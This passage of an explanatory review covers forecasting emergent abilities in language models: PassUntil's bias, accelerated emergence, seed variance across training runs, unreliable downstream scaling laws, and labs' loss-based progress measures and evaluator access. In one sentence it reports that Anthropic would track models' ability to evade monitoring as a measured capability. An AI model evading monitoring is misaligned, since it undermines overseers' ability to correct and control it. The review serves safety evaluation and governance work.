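An ordinary test would probably show nothing for the first two models, which are the ones that make the forecast possible.

If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the procedure stops at the first success, the estimate 1/K averages about nine times the true rate, because lucky early successes give estimates that are far too high. Using more questions doesn't remove this bias. Waiting for two successes and using 1/(K − 1) does, but it takes twice as many attempts on average. These figures follow from the stopping rule and are not in the paper.

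Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the results of a model with 2.4 billion. They trained two series of models on different data and tested them on three tasks: writing short programs (HumanEval), working out dates, and naming films from emoji. They fitted the law either to the average pass rate or to each question separately, also using the loss on the correct answer when a question was too hard.

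| Task | Actual pass rate | Predicted from averages | Predicted question by question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji films | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's abstract gives only the first of these predictions, which was off by 0.05% of the actual value. The question-by-question error for emoji films was 19%. The predictions also extrapolated only a short way, since the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times as much training computation.

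#### Skills that speed up

The law failed on eight tasks in which the model must learn an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. In five of them, the pass rate grew faster with model size than the law predicts, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. In the other three, the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts, so the shape of the curve was uncertain.

Hu and colleagues propose that the acceleration occurs because a model contains several circuits that can each solve the task, and the best of them determines the result. A chain of necessary steps would not explain it. They prove that if each step follows the law, the pass rate for the whole chain grows more slowly than the law predicts, because the easy steps improve first and the hardest one then limits the pass rate.

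An invented example shows why this would be a problem for forecasting. In the smallest model, one circuit passes once in 10,000 attempts, and the logarithm of its pass rate shrinks toward zero by 10% with each doubling of model size. A second circuit passes about 6 times in a million, but the logarithm of its pass rate shrinks by 30% per doubling. The first circuit is ahead in the two smallest models, and extrapolating from it predicts a pass rate of 0.24% for a model 16 times as large as the smallest. At that size, the second circuit passes 5.6% of the time.

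Hu and colleagues found that a two-circuit formula fitted the accelerating tasks better, but the formula also has more adjustable constants, and they did not look for the circuits inside the models. They concluded that forecasting such skills requires understanding the mechanism. This is a good argument for internal measures, since a second circuit might be visible in the activations while it still contributes almost nothing to the answers.

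PassUntil also needs a reliable automatic check and a task that guessing can't solve. On a four-option test, random guesses are right a quarter of the time, which hides a success rate of 1 in 10,000 from real skill. Fine-tuning can be used on such tests, so each method works in some cases where the other doesn't.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another approach, which predicts a later skill from correlated scores on simpler tasks. It reports that emergent abilities are harder to predict this way than other abilities, though not entirely unpredictable.

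### Forecasting a single large run

Both methods extrapolate a curve through a few models, usually with one training run at each size. Zhao and colleagues show that this can mislead when some runs at the same size learn a skill and others don't. In their addition task, changing only the seed could turn a smooth improvement with model size into a sudden jump. Across seeds, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

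Some runs succeeded at the task at model sizes well below the size at which most did. If 10% of runs succeed at a given size, a lab that does three runs has a 73% chance of seeing only failures. It might then conclude that models of this size can't learn the skill.

The average across runs is also a poor forecast for the next run. Suppose 60% of runs at the next size will learn the skill and score 90%, while the rest score zero. The average is 54%, but no run will score close to that. A lab that trains one large model needs separate forecasts of the probability that it learns the skill and its likely score if it does. Snell and colleagues based their uncertainty ranges on the scatter of the data around their fitted law, and they had no repeated runs to estimate how much results vary between seeds.

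How much this matters for the largest models is uncertain. The Qwen2.5 experiments did not repeat the model's pretraining, and the split in the 500-million-parameter version disappeared in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, where all 80 copies trained on the same mixture of data scored around or above chance. However, greater size doesn't always remove the split. In a test of English grammar, small transformers with three layers mostly scored around 70%, while those with six layers scored either 100% or 0%, depending on which of two rules they had learned.

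In the Qwen experiments, the pretraining losses of successful and failed runs formed a single smooth cluster across seeds, so a forecast based on the loss would not distinguish them. Measuring a component within each run might distinguish them, as Howe's alarm distinguished early from late learners in small transformers.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined whether test scores follow the loss smoothly. It reanalyzed 46 tasks from an earlier project that had fitted scores to a simple function of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved predictably. On the other 28, scores either fell as models improved, rose and fell, varied too much, showed no trend or jumped.

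The choice of text for measuring the loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on one collection of web text appeared better than models trained on another when the researchers measured the loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. This is a concern for one use of Snell and colleagues' method. They correctly predicted that the second version of OpenLLaMA would learn MMLU at a higher loss than the first, but the two versions had different training data, so the comparison depended on a shared set of test text.

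Small differences in the test can also matter. CommonsenseQA had an irregular trend in one project and a clean one in another, which used a different number of answer options, among other changes. BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one project only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the failures might therefore disappear with better measurements, and the 39% is not a general success rate for forecasts.

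Lourie and colleagues advise researchers to verify a scaling law in their own setting. A lab could do this by setting aside the results of its largest model and predicting them from the smaller ones. That would expose a poor fit, but it can't rule out a jump that begins at a larger scale. For a single expensive run, the lab would still need to test for the skill during training.

### What frontier developers measure

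In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed pretraining loss as a common measure of progress (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The company published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers therefore can't tell from this forecast which new abilities to test for.

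The timing is uncertain too, because the trend has changed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterwards. Extrapolating from the earlier rate would have underestimated the next year's fall by a factor of seven. Epoch AI also reports, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, that the best score on its combined benchmark index began rising 90% faster in April 2024.

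Losses are also hard to compare across companies because their models divide text into tokens differently. If two models each have an average loss of 1.2 nats per word, but one uses 1 token per word and the other uses 1.5, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so the losses need adjusting before a shared limit can apply.

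Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The loss does not reflect progress from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss but overall capability scores of 127 and 142.5, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 against 149). Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o and o3 also have about the same loss and attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

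These comparisons weaken the assumption behind Snell and colleagues' law that models with the same pretraining loss have similar abilities. The assumption held for the OpenLLaMA checkpoints, which differed mainly in size and amount of training data. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed most of the progress in that period.

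According to 凤凰网, Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic already fits trend lines to overall ability. A passage quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a line through eight earlier Claude models that rises by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about one point above it. Such a line can show that progress has sped up, but an average over many benchmarks gives little information about when a model gains any one skill.

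For specific dangers, developers name the skill first and then test for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify intolerable abilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training to build biological weapons. In one kind of test, novices simulate the key steps with and without the model's help. METR's tests of public models concentrate on skills relevant to AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these skills are also getting harder to measure.

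None of these measures tracks how a component forms inside a network. Developers may use internal progress measures without publishing them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 relies substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of faster progress.

### What internal measures would need

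To use an internal measure, a lab would first need to know which components a skill requires. Researchers worked these out for induction and modular addition by studying networks that had already learned them. For larger models, a possible shortcut is to fine-tune a copy until it shows the skill, identify the components that matter, and then look for early versions of them in the main run. This would work only if ordinary training builds the same components as fine-tuning, which is the part of Snell and colleagues' result that remains unexplained. Judging by the accelerating tasks, a lab that watched one circuit could also miss another that later overtakes it.

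The lab would also have to measure often enough to leave time for a response. If Howe's ratio for induction applied to a skill that appears on day 60 of a training run, the alarm would come around day 50. Weekly checkpoints might then leave only a few days to act. Computing the measure during training would avoid storing every checkpoint, but researchers would need saved weights to test a component they had not thought of at the time. Measurements would have to continue through reinforcement learning, where large gains can occur with no change in the pretraining loss. The experiments on components described so far provide little evidence about that stage.

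Comparison runs in which the skill cannot form are harder to provide. To show with 95% confidence that an alarm's false-alarm rate is below 5%, a lab would need 59 such runs with no false alarms. No lab will repeat a frontier run 59 times, so the comparison runs would have to be much smaller. The lab could prevent the skill from forming by leaving the relevant examples out of the training data, as Howe did for induction. For a broad skill such as planning, those examples are hard to identify, and removing them would change much else about the model. Howe's grokking alarms failed when the task or training method changed, which is a reason to doubt that a false-alarm rate measured on small models would hold for a large one.

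Outside evaluators could run PassUntil with ordinary access to a model's answers, and they could repeat Snell and colleagues' test if the developer let them fine-tune its checkpoints. Internal measures require access to activations or weights, and evaluators need that access during training for a warning to be useful. Anthropic plans to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

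Even when evaluators have access, the public may not be able to check their evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators had extensive access and could publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. A measure that shows how a new skill forms could be just as useful to competitors, so evaluators would need to agree in advance on what they may report when an alarm goes off.
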